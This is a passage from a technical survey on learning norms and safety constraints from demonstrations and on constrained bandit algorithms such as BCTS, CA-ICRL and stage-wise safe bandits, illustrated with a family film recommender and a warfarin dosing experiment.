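Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits, and $\sigma$ depends on the problem. The BEAR algorithm explores where the total error bound is largest. A second algorithm, PCSE, considers only policies that might still be optimal, which are those with nearly the highest reward and a cost close to the limit. Errors about states that no sensible policy would visit have little effect, so PCSE does not sample those states.

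In four small grid worlds, PCSE needed fewer samples than five other strategies, including random exploration, and reached similar final performance. In two grids, the learned constraint never fully matched the true one. The missing parts made no difference to what the expert did, so better exploration could not have revealed them.

These algorithms may enter forbidden states while they explore, but the recommender could ask the parents the same kind of question without showing anyone a film. It could ask them to choose between a short horror film and a long comedy, both of which their daughter would probably give five stars. If they chose the comedy, that would rule out a general ban on long films.

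### Stating the remaining doubt

When the data cannot settle the matter, an algorithm can at least report how likely each candidate is. The Bayesian approach assigns each constraint a prior probability $P(C)$, which reflects what the designers believed beforehand, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations:

$$P(C \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid C)\, P(C)}{\sum_{C'} P(\mathcal{D} \mid C')\, P(C')}$$

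Suppose the designers assign a probability of 80% to a ban on horror alone, 10% to a ban on long films alone, and 10% to both bans. The forty evenings are equally likely under all three constraints, so observing them leaves these probabilities unchanged. The recommender would then put the chance that the parents object to a short horror film at 90%, and to a long comedy at 20%. Both numbers come entirely from the designers' prior beliefs. If the parents put on a long comedy one evening, only the ban on horror alone remains possible. A method that returned a single constraint would have picked one of the three from the start, without indicating that the data fit all three equally well.

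Several methods, including VICRL, learn a distribution over possible constraints. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that these methods then reduce the distribution to its average. The average constraint may well be looser than the true one, and users cannot ask for a more cautious constraint when they have few demonstrations.

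In their own method, CA-ICRL, the user states a required confidence $\lambda$, such as 90%. The algorithm then looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For each trajectory $\tau$, it considers the unknown share $\phi(\tau)$ of people who would judge the trajectory safe. A neural network compares $\tau$ with every demonstration and produces two counts, one of evidence that it is safe and one of evidence that it is not. The counts define a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Instead of the average, CA-ICRL uses the value $\phi^*(\tau)$ that the true share exceeds with the required confidence:

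$$P\big(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi^*(\tau)\big) \ge \lambda$$

Suppose a lane change resembles four demonstrated ones and the network outputs no evidence against it. The average of the distribution is 0.83, but at 90% confidence CA-ICRL would use 0.63. With nineteen similar demonstrations, these values rise to 0.95 and 0.89. More similar demonstrations therefore loosen the constraint at the same confidence level.

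Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway tasks, repeating each experiment 50 times. At a required confidence of 70%, the robots' violation rates fell below 30% on every task except the pendulum, which is hard for all ICRL methods. In one test with the two-legged walker, they used 150 demonstrations and varied the required confidence from 30% to 90%. Higher confidence led to fewer violations and less reward.

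The CA-ICRL paper compares the violation rate directly with the confidence level, but the confidence level concerns whether the learned constraint is strict enough. A policy can comply with the true limit by luck when the learned constraint is too loose, or violate a learned constraint that is strict enough. Violation rates below 30% are therefore consistent with 70% confidence but do not confirm it. In a separate check of whether predicted probabilities matched the actual share of safe trajectories, CA-ICRL did better than VICRL on four robots and about equally well on the pendulum.

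With CA-ICRL, the user can also tell when there are too few demonstrations. The user sets a target reward and a confidence level. If the policy cannot reach the target under a constraint strict enough for that confidence level, the user collects more demonstrations and tries again. For the walker at 80% confidence, violation rates were below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with more demonstrations. A higher reward target required more demonstrations.

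The stated confidence depends on the assumptions that the reward is known and that the demonstrators make no mistakes, and the method does not check either one. The method is also slow because it compares each new trajectory with every demonstration. The robot experiments took about 80 hours on average.

A missed reward target also doesn't show which demonstrations are missing. In the family's case, a recommender that requires high confidence would probably block both the short horror film and the long comedy, since neither resembles anything the parents have chosen. The reward would fall short, and the designers would ask for more evenings of demonstrations. But if the parents supplied another forty short comedies, the long comedy would still be unlike all of them.

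## Weighing a learned norm against reward in a bandit

A recommender that has learned the parents' norm must apply it every evening while still learning what the daughter enjoys. Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling (BCTS), an algorithm Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced in 2018, predicts how much she would enjoy each film and how acceptable her parents would find it, then adds the two predictions.

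In the teaching phase, the program sees a context and proposes an option, and the teacher answers yes or no. From $N$ such answers it builds a bell-shaped distribution for each option over the weights that predict acceptability, just as ordinary Thompson sampling does for reward. The teacher then leaves and the online phase begins. At each step the program draws reward weights $\tilde\mu_k$ and acceptability weights $\tilde\mu^e_k$ for every option $k$, and chooses the option with the highest score:

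$$\sigma\, \tilde\mu_k^\top c(t) \;+\; (1-\sigma)\, (\tilde\mu^e_k)^\top c(t)$$

The score is $\sigma$ times the predicted reward plus $1-\sigma$ times the predicted acceptability. The designer sets $\sigma$ from 0, where only the norm counts, to 1, where only reward counts. In the orchestrator of Noothigattu and colleagues, a higher weight favors the norm instead. After each choice, the program observes the reward and updates its reward distribution for that option. It never updates the acceptability distributions, because it gets no feedback on whether the choice was acceptable.

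### A price on the norm

Suppose film A has a predicted reward of 0.9 and a predicted acceptability of 0.1, while film B has 0.5 and 0.9. At $\sigma = 0.25$, film A scores $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$ and film B scores 0.80, so the program recommends B. At $\sigma = 0.75$, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.60, so the program recommends A. The recommendation changes from B to A at $\sigma = 2/3$.

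The rule therefore trades the norm off against reward and does not forbid anything. One unit of acceptability is worth $(1-\sigma)/\sigma$ units of reward, which is 3 units at $\sigma = 0.25$ and a third of a unit at $\sigma = 0.75$. Film A offers 0.4 more reward and 0.8 less acceptability, so it wins when one unit of acceptability is worth less than half a unit of reward.

A large enough penalty can have the same effect as a ban. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so one film's reward can exceed another's by at most 1, while at $\sigma = 0.25$ the gap of 0.8 in acceptability carries a penalty of 2.4. But this protection depends on accurate predictions. If the parents' answers had left film A with a predicted acceptability of 0.8, the penalty would be only 0.3 and the program would recommend A even at $\sigma = 0.25$. The program will also recommend an unacceptable film if every film on offer is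 unacceptable, unless the designers have added "no film" as an option. By contrast, the algorithm in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) first removes the options that fail a sampled estimate of the constraint, so it cannot choose them however high their reward.

The program can also start breaking the norm without anyone changing $\sigma$. Suppose the parents choose $\sigma = 0.75$, and in the first week the program does not yet know how much their daughter likes horror. It predicts a reward of 0.5 for film A, so A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.60. The program recommends B, and the parents see nothing wrong. As she rates other films, the predicted reward for A rises, and once it passes 0.77 the program recommends A.

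The random draws cause some violations too. In the online phase, BCTS keeps drawing acceptability weights from distributions that no longer change, so an option the teacher gave little information about will occasionally look acceptable by chance. Choosing that option may violate the norm, and the program learns nothing about the norm from the result. Using the average of each distribution would prevent these chance violations, but the program would repeat any error in the average every time.

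Balakrishnan and colleagues intended people to set the weight themselves. VentureBeat's *IBM researchers train AI to follow code of ethics* describes their film demonstration, in which parents use a slider to balance the norm against the child's preferences. Parents would have trouble knowing where to put the slider, because the number of unsuitable films recommended at any given position depends on the catalogue, the child's tastes and the accuracy of the predictions.

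A penalty that works in one situation can fail in another, as a driving simulation in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (2022) shows. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues expressed rules such as keeping away from other cars either as a penalty on the reward or as a constraint. Both versions worked on an ordinary road. When the task changed to pulling over, the penalty was too strong and the car did not pull over. When three vehicles blocked the road, the penalty was too weak and the car tried to drive between them. With the constraint, the car pulled over in the first case and stopped in the second, without any adjustment. In all three scenes, the car earned less reward under even the smallest penalty that kept it within the limit than it did under the constraint.

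### The two regret theorems

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove two upper bounds on the regret of BCTS, each measured against a different policy. Let $G(T)$ be the known bound on the regret of ordinary Thompson sampling after $T$ steps. It grows like $T^{(1+z)/2} \ln T$ for some constant $z$ between 0 and 1, which is slower than $T$, so the average regret per step shrinks toward zero.

The first theorem compares BCTS with the policy that earns the most reward and ignores the norm. With high probability,

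$$R(T) \;\le\; \sigma\, G(T) \;+\; (1-\sigma)\, c_{\max}\, T\, \lVert \tilde\mu^*_{\max} + \mu^e_{\min} \rVert_2$$

where $c_{\max}$ is a constant and the last factor comes from the weights for reward and acceptability. At $\sigma = 1$, only the ordinary bound remains. For any smaller $\sigma$ there is a second term that grows in proportion to $T$, so the bound allows a loss at every step that no amount of learning removes.

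Some such term is unavoidable, because even an algorithm that knew the norm perfectly would lose reward by obeying it. If the parents' norm rules out film A every evening and the best alternative is film B, the loss is 0.4 per evening, or 146 over a year. Balakrishnan and colleagues take the theorem to mean that the ordinary bound returns if nearly the same policy is best under both the norm and the reward. That is plausible, but their printed formula contains the sum of two quantities, not their difference, and the sum does not vanish when the two are alike.

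The second theorem changes the comparison. The best policy is now the one that maximizes the weighted score itself, with the true reward and acceptability weights and an ideal balance $\sigma^*$:

$$R(T) \;\le\; \max(\sigma^*, \sigma)\, G(T) \;+\; \max(1-\sigma^*, 1-\sigma)\, G(N)$$

Both terms grow more slowly than the number of steps or teaching answers, which would be a much better bound, but the theorem cannot hold as stated for every pair of weights. Suppose the ideal balance is 0.75 and the designer picks 0.25. The best policy recommends film A every evening, while BCTS recommends B and loses 0.4 of reward each time, however long it runs. Even with the right balance, errors remaining from a short teaching phase affect every later choice, yet the second term does not grow with $T$. The bound is believable only if the designer has chosen the ideal weight and the teaching has made the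 acceptability estimates nearly exact.

Neither theorem limits behavioral error, the number of times the program breaks the norm. The evidence on that comes from two experiments.

### Films

The film experiment reversed the roles in the family's case, making the users the arms and the films the contexts. At each step the program received a film, described by its genres, and chose which of 100 users to recommend it to. A horror film that was unsuitable for a teenager could therefore go to an adult who liked it almost as much. A recommender that serves one child can't send the film to someone else, so the experiment probably understates how much enjoyment she would lose because of the norm.

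The program learned the norm from 200 films and then made 50,000 choices with other films. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the procedure five times with different teaching films. They also compared two ways of choosing which user to ask about in the teaching phase, Thompson sampling (the adaptive version) and random selection. The table gives the average number of violations and the average regret per choice after 50,000 teaching answers.

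| Weight on reward, $\sigma$ | Random questions: errors / regret | Adaptive questions: errors / regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0.289 | 322 / 0.288 |
| 0.25 | 7 / 0.245 | 349 / 0.242 |
| 0.50 | 200 / 0.205 | 525 / 0.224 |
| 0.75 | 2,582 / 0.183 | 2,198 / 0.212 |
| 1 | 27,541 / 0.182 | 23,390 / 0.182 |
| True constraint as a filter | 0 / 0.222 | 0 / 0.220 |

With random questions, the program at $\sigma = 0.75$ made about a tenth as many errors as one that ignored the norm, and its regret was almost the same, presumably because many users would enjoy a given film about equally. Reducing errors from 2,582 to 7 increased regret considerably more.

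At $\sigma = 0.5$ the program had lower regret than the one that filtered with the true constraint. Its 200 violations can explain at most 0.004 of the 0.017 difference per choice, because each could have added at most 1 to the total reward. The rest must come from differences in how the two programs explored and learned, so a fully compliant program could achieve lower regret than the filter did.

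The teacher gave many answers in total, but not an unreasonable number per user. There were only 20,000 combinations of a user and a teaching film, so with 50,000 answers the teacher answered many questions more than once. But 5,000 random questions come to about 50 per user, roughly the number of titles that the parents marked. After 5,000 answers, the program at $\sigma = 0.25$ made 258 errors in 50,000 choices, and after 10,000 answers it made 31.

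In both experiments, Balakrishnan and colleagues constructed the constraints, and a program, rather than a person, taught the learner by looking up the answers. The teaching therefore included none of the hesitation, contradictions or exceptions that might come from a person. The film norm was also based on the same genres used to describe each film to the learner, so the experiment could not show what happens when the descriptions leave out something that matters to the parents.

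### Warfarin doses

The second experiment used records of patients who took warfarin, an anticoagulant whose correct dose varies greatly from person to person. The context had 39 features, such as age, sex and other drugs. The program chose a low, medium or high dose, or no dose, and earned reward for the correct one. Balakrishnan and colleagues randomly added two invented features to the records, and assumed that warfarin would seriously harm the quality of life of any patient who had both. The norm was to give such patients no warfarin.

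This norm conflicts directly with the reward. The records contain a correct dose for every patient, so withholding the drug never earns a reward, and there is no equivalent of sending the film to somebody else. The table shows the results over 20,000 choices, made after 50,000 teaching answers as before.

| Weight on reward, $\sigma$ | Random questions: errors / regret | Adaptive questions: errors / regret |
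|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 / 0.732 | 93 / 0.759 |
| 0.25 | 183 / 0.523 | 2,705 / 0.522 |
| 0.50 | 4,173 / 0.393 | 4,941 / 0.380 |
| 0.75 | 4,989 / 0.368 | 5,049 / 0.368 |
| 1 | 5,111 / 0.370 | 5,142 / 0.368 |
| True constraint as a filter | 0 / 0.527 | 0 / 0.528 |

Balakrishnan and colleagues write that adaptive teaching with 50,000 answers at $\sigma = 0.25$ leads to about 75 errors per 1,000 choices, with regret on par with the filter. In their tables, that error rate is for 5,000 answers, with 1,488 errors in total. The tables list 2,705 errors for 50,000 answers, or about 135 per 1,000 choices.

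Both error rates understate how often the program broke the norm when it applied, because they are calculated over all patients and the norm concerned only some of them. A program that maximizes only reward gains nothing by withholding warfarin, so its roughly 5,100 errors are probably close to the number of patients with both features. The filter's regret fits this estimate. The reward-seeking program found the correct dose about 63% of the time, and losing those correct doses for a quarter of the patients would raise regret by 0.16, which is the difference in the table. If the estimate is right, 75 errors per 1,000 choices means that the program gave warfarin to nearly three in ten of the patients who should not have had it. It gave the drug to about half of them after 50,000 adaptive questions and to fewer than 4% after 50,000 random ones.

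The same weight also had very different effects in the two experiments. With random questions and $\sigma = 0.5$, the program broke the norm in 0.4% of its film choices and 21% of its warfarin choices. About four in five of the patients to whom the norm applied still received the drug, so the norm had little effect on their treatment. A designer who had tuned the weight on films would have had no warning of this.

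### Why random questions taught more

Balakrishnan and colleagues were surprised that random teaching worked better than adaptive teaching in the film experiment. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 or below, it led to fewer errors at every number of answers they tried. It also improved with more answers, while adaptive teaching did not improve steadily. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the program made 572 errors after 5,000 adaptive answers and 542 after 100,000.

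The likely reason is that Thompson sampling is designed to collect reward while it learns, and in the teaching phase the reward is a yes. Given a horror film, the program soon finds some adults the teacher approves and keeps naming them. It seldom asks about teenagers, so its estimates for them remain imprecise. In the online phase, the ratings may be highest for a teenager, and the program must then rely on those estimates. Random questions waste some answers on easy cases but cover all users about equally.

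The warfarin results suggest another problem. Adaptive teaching did well when the program ignored reward, with 86 errors after 100,000 answers. But at $\sigma = 0.25$, errors rose from 1,488 after 5,000 answers to 4,714 after 100,000. The program can get a yes by identifying the most acceptable option, but to weigh acceptability against reward, it also needs to estimate how much more acceptable that option is than the others. Adaptive teaching may never produce an accurate estimate, because it stops collecting answers about options it predicts the teacher will reject. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test either explanation.

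Lindner and colleagues' 2022 work supports the idea that the problem was what the adaptive questions were designed to find out. Their algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), also learns a constraint first and applies it afterward, but it takes the reward as known. It searches for the permitted option with the highest reward and asks about options that could still be it. Suppose the parents certainly allow a comedy with a reward of 0.7. ACOL asks about a shark film worth 0.9 that they might or might not allow. It does not ask about a documentary worth 0.6, because the comedy has a higher reward, or about a film they certainly forbid.

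In simulations, ACOL needed fewer answers than random questioning did. In a small test with ten options, Lindner and colleagues compared a simplified version of ACOL with two reward-seeking algorithms. The one that always queried the most rewarding option whose status was still in doubt needed more answers than ACOL, and the one that queried only options already known to be permitted needed many more. In the driving simulation, ACOL needed about 100,000 yes/no answers to guarantee the right choice. A version with narrower error margins than the theory requires needed about 1,000, which is still more than most parents would give, and it chose correctly in their tests but without the guarantee.

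ACOL would need changes to fit BCTS, because the recommender does not know the rewards during teaching. It might skip the documentary because it predicted a reward of 0.6, and later learn from the daughter's ratings that she would have loved it. By then the parents are no longer there to say whether she may watch it.

### Asking while the system is in use

Balakrishnan and colleagues planned to let the program ask the teacher questions during the online phase. Their 2018 film demonstration already let users add examples and change $\sigma$, but they report no study of how people used these controls. There appears to be no later test of BCTS with human teachers. In the closest work, related bandit algorithms can ask for help, but usually with the task rather than with a norm.

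The best evidence from real users comes from a robot that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. In *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani et al., 2024), the robot can pick up a piece of food in six ways or ask the person which one to use. Questions are tiring, so the researchers first had 106 people answer such questions during other tasks and rate the workload. They used the ratings to predict how much of a burden the next question would be.

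Before asking the user for help, the robot weighs the workload this would add against how wrong its own choice might be. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance of success for the best method and 60% for the second best, and each prediction could be off by 20 percentage points. In the worst case, the second method succeeds 80% of the time and the first only 50%, a gap of 30 points. The robot asks for help when this gap is larger than the predicted workload times a factor set by the designers. In a study with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, its success rate was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked, and it added 47% less to the users' workload than a robot that always asked.

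The robot could see afterward whether the food was on the fork. A recommender gets no such signal about the norm, and this matters for when it should ask. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, have the program consult an expert when its own policy is undecided, which they measure by entropy:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

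A recommender that is split evenly between a comedy and a horror film has an entropy of 0.69, and one that picks the horror film 98% of the time has an entropy of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, only the undecided recommender asks. If the daughter's ratings have made the recommender certain that she wants horror, it will not consult her parents, although that is when they would most want it to. To follow a norm, the recommender should ask when it is unsure whether a film is acceptable. Seraj and colleagues used simulated experts who gave correct advice with a set probability, and consulted them only during training.

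Asking also has a cost that no clever timing removes completely. Agarwal, Gentile and Marinov (2023), in *Leveraging User-Triggered Supervision in Contextual Bandits*, study programs such as text prediction, where a user who dislikes the suggestion types the word they wanted. The program can also make sure of learning the right word by leaving the suggestion blank, but it earns nothing on that turn. Its constraint is to stay close, on average, to what users would have chosen themselves. If $\mathrm{Reg}_c$ is the total amount by which it falls short on the constraint and $\mathrm{Reg}_r$ the total reward it loses, then in the worst case

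$$\mathrm{Reg}_r \;\gtrsim\; \min\!\left( T\epsilon,\; \frac{T}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Reg}_c}} \right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average shortfall that the designers tolerate. Unless $\epsilon$ is very small, a program that limits its shortfall on the constraint to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ must lose reward on the order of $T^{3/4}$. For 50,000 choices these are about 220 and 3,300, leaving out constant factors. The best even balance is $T^{2/3}$ for both, or about 1,360.

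The program can do much better when good and bad choices are clearly separated. One of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues propose keeps every policy that fits the user's earlier answers, and asks only when two of these policies would make very different choices in the current situation. With clear separation, the number of questions grows extremely slowly with $T$. In the family's case, the program would not ask about short comedies, which every plausible norm permits. It would ask about a short horror film, because a ban on horror would exclude it but a ban on long films would not. Agarwal and colleagues proved these results but did not test them with users.

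*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) uses a product instead of a weighted sum. Each choice has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the program tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over all steps. One choice that is certain to end in catastrophe makes the product zero, however good the others are, whereas in the BCTS score a high enough reward can make up for low acceptability. The program can consult a mentor at any step, and the aim is for it to eventually do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. It would still need the parents to be available now and then, but BCTS assumes that they have left for good.

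## Bandits that keep within a safety limit while learning

In Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling (BCTS), a high enough predicted reward can outweigh the norm. Other bandit algorithms stay within a set limit with high probability, even while learning. Conservative bandits keep the total reward above a set share of what an existing policy would have earned. Stage-wise safe bandits keep the penalty for every choice below a limit. While in use, both need information about the quantity they constrain, but a recommender gets none about the parents' norm.

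### A share of the baseline's reward

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company whose manager wants to experiment with its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. An ordinary bandit algorithm tries everything at first and might lose far more. Wu and colleagues therefore require that after every step $t$

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \bar r(s) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\, \bar r_0\, t$$

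where $\bar r(s)$ is the expected reward of the option chosen at step $s$, $\bar r_0$ is the expected reward of the baseline (the existing website), and $\alpha$ is the share the company can afford to lose.

Suppose the film service's old recommender earns an average reward of 0.5 per evening, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A new recommender must then average at least 0.45. Each evening on which it copies the old one adds 0.05 to a reserve. An unfamiliar film might earn nothing and use up 0.45 of that reserve, so the new recommender must copy the old one for nine evenings and can first try an unfamiliar film on the tenth.

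The algorithm, Conservative UCB, looks for the option with the highest reward that the data still allow, its "upper confidence bound". Before choosing that option, it checks that the reserve would not fall below zero even if every alternative had the lowest reward the data allow. If the check fails, it chooses the baseline. With $K$ alternatives, and leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most of the order

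$$\sqrt{KT} + \frac{K}{\alpha\, \bar r_0}$$

The first term also applies to an unrestricted algorithm, and the second is the extra regret due to the safety limit. For a simpler algorithm that builds up its whole reserve before it experiments, the first term is multiplied by $1/(\alpha \bar r_0)$. With four alternatives, 10,000 choices and the figures above, regret is on the order of 280 for Wu and colleagues' algorithm and 4,000 for the simpler one. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case. In simulations where one alternative was slightly better than the baseline and three were worse, their algorithm's average regret eventually came close to that of an unrestricted algorithm.

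Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the idea to contextual bandits, where the baseline's reward changes with the situation. They showed that the total reward lost to caution stops growing after a while, so it matters less the longer the system is used.

A guarantee about total reward still allows a very bad evening if earlier ones went well. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, instead require the expected reward of each choice to reach a threshold. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) set that threshold at a fraction of the baseline's reward. For the family, the expected reward would have to be at least 0.45 every evening.

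None of this protects the parents' norm. If the daughter loves horror films, each one raises the total reward and adds to the reserve.

### A limit on every choice

Protecting the norm requires a separate measure of cost. Let the cost of a film be the probability that it gives the daughter nightmares, and suppose her parents accept at most 10%. A stage-wise safe bandit estimates the cost $\hat c_t(x)$ of each option $x$ from experience, together with an uncertainty $w_t(x)$. It considers only options for which

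$$\hat c_t(x) + w_t(x) \;\le\; \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the limit. Suppose a film has an estimated cost of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.05. The estimate is below the limit of 0.10, but the true cost could be as high as 0.13, so the system bars the film. Once the uncertainty has fallen to 0.015, the highest plausible cost is 0.095 and the system admits the film. Because uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data, this takes about eleven times as much relevant evidence.

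The evidence can come from other films. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, assume that the cost is a weighted sum of an option's features, and calculate the uncertainty as

$$w_t(x) = \beta_t \sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1} x}, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^\top$$

The matrix $V_t$ summarizes the features of all earlier choices and starts as $\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. The square root is small for an option that resembles many of those choices. The factor $\beta_t$ is large enough that, with high probability, the true cost of every option stays within its margin at every step. As long as this holds, no admitted option exceeds the limit.

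Their algorithm, Safe-LTS, draws plausible reward weights, as ordinary Thompson sampling does, and takes the best option that passes the test. At first, few options pass, and the best one may not be among them. The draws therefore have to vary more than usual, so that the algorithm keeps trying options near the edge of the set that passes. The proof requires more of this extra variation when the limit is tighter. In simulations of 10,000 steps, the algorithm's regret was of the same order as that of Thompson sampling given the full set of safe options.

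If the best option lies exactly at the limit, with a cost of 0.10, it can be hard to reach because it will normally fail the test while any uncertainty remains. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) found that the regret bound of their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, is of order $\sqrt{T}$ if the best option is below the limit by a known margin. For $T = 10{,}000$ choices, that is 100. If there is no margin, or nobody knows it, the bound rises to $T^{2/3}$, or about 460.

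### A safe place to start

Before any data arrive, every option might exceed the limit, so the test alone would rule out all of them. These methods therefore assume that the designers already know a safe option. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that without a known safe policy, a system would have to start with an arbitrary one and risk breaking the constraint.

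Safe-LUCB begins with options so weak that they would be safe whatever the unknown weights were. It chooses among these at random for a while, then gradually widens the set. This works well for doses, because a doctor can give none, a little, or slightly more than last time. Amani et al. and Moradipari et al. both assume such a continuous range of options. Films don't fit this assumption, because the recommender cannot test how a horror film affects the daughter's sleep by showing her a small part of it.

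Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, avoid the problem by applying the limit to a lottery over options. Suppose the parents know a film with a cost of 0.02. The recommender can then show the uncertain film, whose cost may be as high as 0.13, with probability $p$ as long as

$$0.13\,p + 0.02\,(1-p) \le 0.10$$

which allows a probability of up to 73%. Each showing provides evidence about the uncertain film, so the system can learn about it before it passes the test on its own.

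However, the limit no longer applies to the film the daughter actually sees. By the same calculation, on about one evening in twelve the system could show her a film that was certain to give her nightmares. This may be acceptable for a budget, but not for a norm that rules out particular films. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) covers both kinds of guarantee.

The safe option also has to be comfortably safe. The regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm, OPLB, is of order

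$$\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{\epsilon - c_0}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $c_0$ is the cost of the safe option. If that cost were 0.09 instead of 0.02, the bound would be eight times as large, because the recommender could include risky films only rarely. Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that some dependence on this gap is unavoidable.

Most of these results assume linear costs. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) allows many nonlinear costs. At each step, its algorithm, CS-UCCB, keeps every cost function that fits the data well enough and chooses a lottery over actions that would meet the limit under all of them. The limit applies in each context separately, so extra caution on weekends cannot make up for too much risk on a school night.

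The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | The limit applies to | What the system observes after each choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | Each option chosen | The loss, which also reveals the cost | $\sqrt{T}$ or $T^{2/3}$ |
| Safe-LTS | Each option chosen | The reward and a noisy measure of the cost | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |
| OPLB | The average cost of a lottery | The reward and a noisy measure of the cost | $d\sqrt{T}/(\epsilon-c_0)$ |
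| CS-UCCB | The average cost of a lottery in each context | The reward and cost of the chosen option | $\sqrt{T}$ |

### When nobody reports the cost

All four algorithms learn about the cost from what happens after each choice. Hu and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial in which doctors observe whether a dose harmed the patient. The recommender would need a similar report every morning about how the daughter slept, but it receives only her rating.

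Safe-LUCB needs no separate report of the cost because it assumes that the same unknown weights determine both the loss and the cost, and that the designers know how the two are related. In the family's case, the designers would need a formula for calculating the parents' disapproval from the daughter's enjoyment, and no such formula exists.

The phrase "unknown constraints" in this literature can therefore mislead. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), the constraints are unknown in advance and may change over time, but the learner observes how far each choice violated them. Papadopoulos and Vouros assume that costs are unobservable, but their method is for sequences of actions, and it accepts some potentially unsafe steps for higher reward. No published bandit algorithm appears to guarantee that every choice stays within a safety limit when the norm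 is known only from demonstrations.

Designers can still build a substitute by learning the constraint beforehand. Suppose the parents say yes or no to several hundred films. The cost of a film is now the probability that they would refuse it, which the recommender can estimate from their answers, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It can then apply the same test as before and use Thompson sampling only among the films that pass. This would replace the weighted score in BCTS with a filter. If the parents had supplied demonstrations instead, the method of Subramanian and colleagues, which learns a constraint at a chosen confidence level, could provide the safety margin.

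Once the parents stop answering, however, the uncertainty stays the same. A film with an estimated cost of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.05 remains barred however long the system runs. If it would have given 0.1 more reward than the best admitted film, the recommender loses 36.5 units of reward in each year of daily use. The regret then grows in proportion to $T$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for a system that keeps learning about costs.

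The safety guarantee also changes. With high probability, every film shown now satisfies the learned constraint. Suppose the recommender describes films only by genre, and the parents would refuse 5 dramas in every 100 because they are harrowing. With enough answers, the recommender estimates a 0.05 probability of refusal for every drama, with almost no uncertainty. All dramas then pass the test, including the harrowing ones, which the parents would almost certainly refuse.

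In symbols, let $c(x)$ be the true cost and $c_L(x)$ the closest approximation that the features allow. For an admitted film, the guarantee gives $c_L(x) \le \epsilon$, so all that follows for the true cost is

$$c(x) \;\le\; \epsilon + \big(c(x) - c_L(x)\big)$$

More answers reduce the uncertainty about $c_L$ but do not change the difference in brackets. For a harrowing drama, this difference is about 0.95, so the guarantee is uninformative.

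Bandits that observe costs can suffer from the same error, since their proofs also assume that the model can represent the true cost. But a clinical trial would at least record the patients who were harmed, while the recommender might record a five-star rating when it breaks a norm.

### Learning the constraint by asking

If designers have to learn a constraint by asking questions, they should choose the questions well. ACOL, a method Lindner and colleagues published in 2022, chooses them when the rewards are known. In one example, a manufacturer wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers like. Calories are easy to calculate, but each taste test is expensive. The manufacturer may test unpopular cookies as long as the final recipe meets the 95% requirement.

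For each option, ACOL calculates a lower bound $l_t(x)$ and an upper bound $u_t(x)$ on the cost. It concentrates on reducing the uncertainty about the set

$$U_t = \{\, x : \; l_t(x) \le \epsilon < u_t(x) \;\text{ and }\; r(x) > \bar r_t \,\}$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the highest reward among the options that are already certain to be permitted. When the set is empty, no uncertain option could be better than the best permitted one, and the algorithm stops. The film with an estimated cost of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.05 would be in this set if its reward were high enough. A stage-wise safe bandit could not show that film by itself, but ACOL can ask the parents about it directly.

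Options whose cost is near the limit need the most questions. In the worst case, the number of questions grows with $d$ divided by the square of the smallest distance between any option's cost and the limit. Reducing that distance from 0.05 to 0.02 requires about six times as many questions.

In one experiment, Lindner and colleagues used one valuable option just inside the limit, another just outside it, and a varying number of options that were clearly permitted but had no reward. Adding worthless options increased the number of questions needed by random questioning, but not by ACOL. ACOL also performed nearly as well as an idealized algorithm that used the true constraint to choose its questions.

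In the same work, one comparison algorithm stayed safe while learning by querying only options already known to be permitted. It got stuck in most of the test problems because information about those options did not establish that any others were safe. It worked in the ten-option test only because the options there were ordered from low to high cost.

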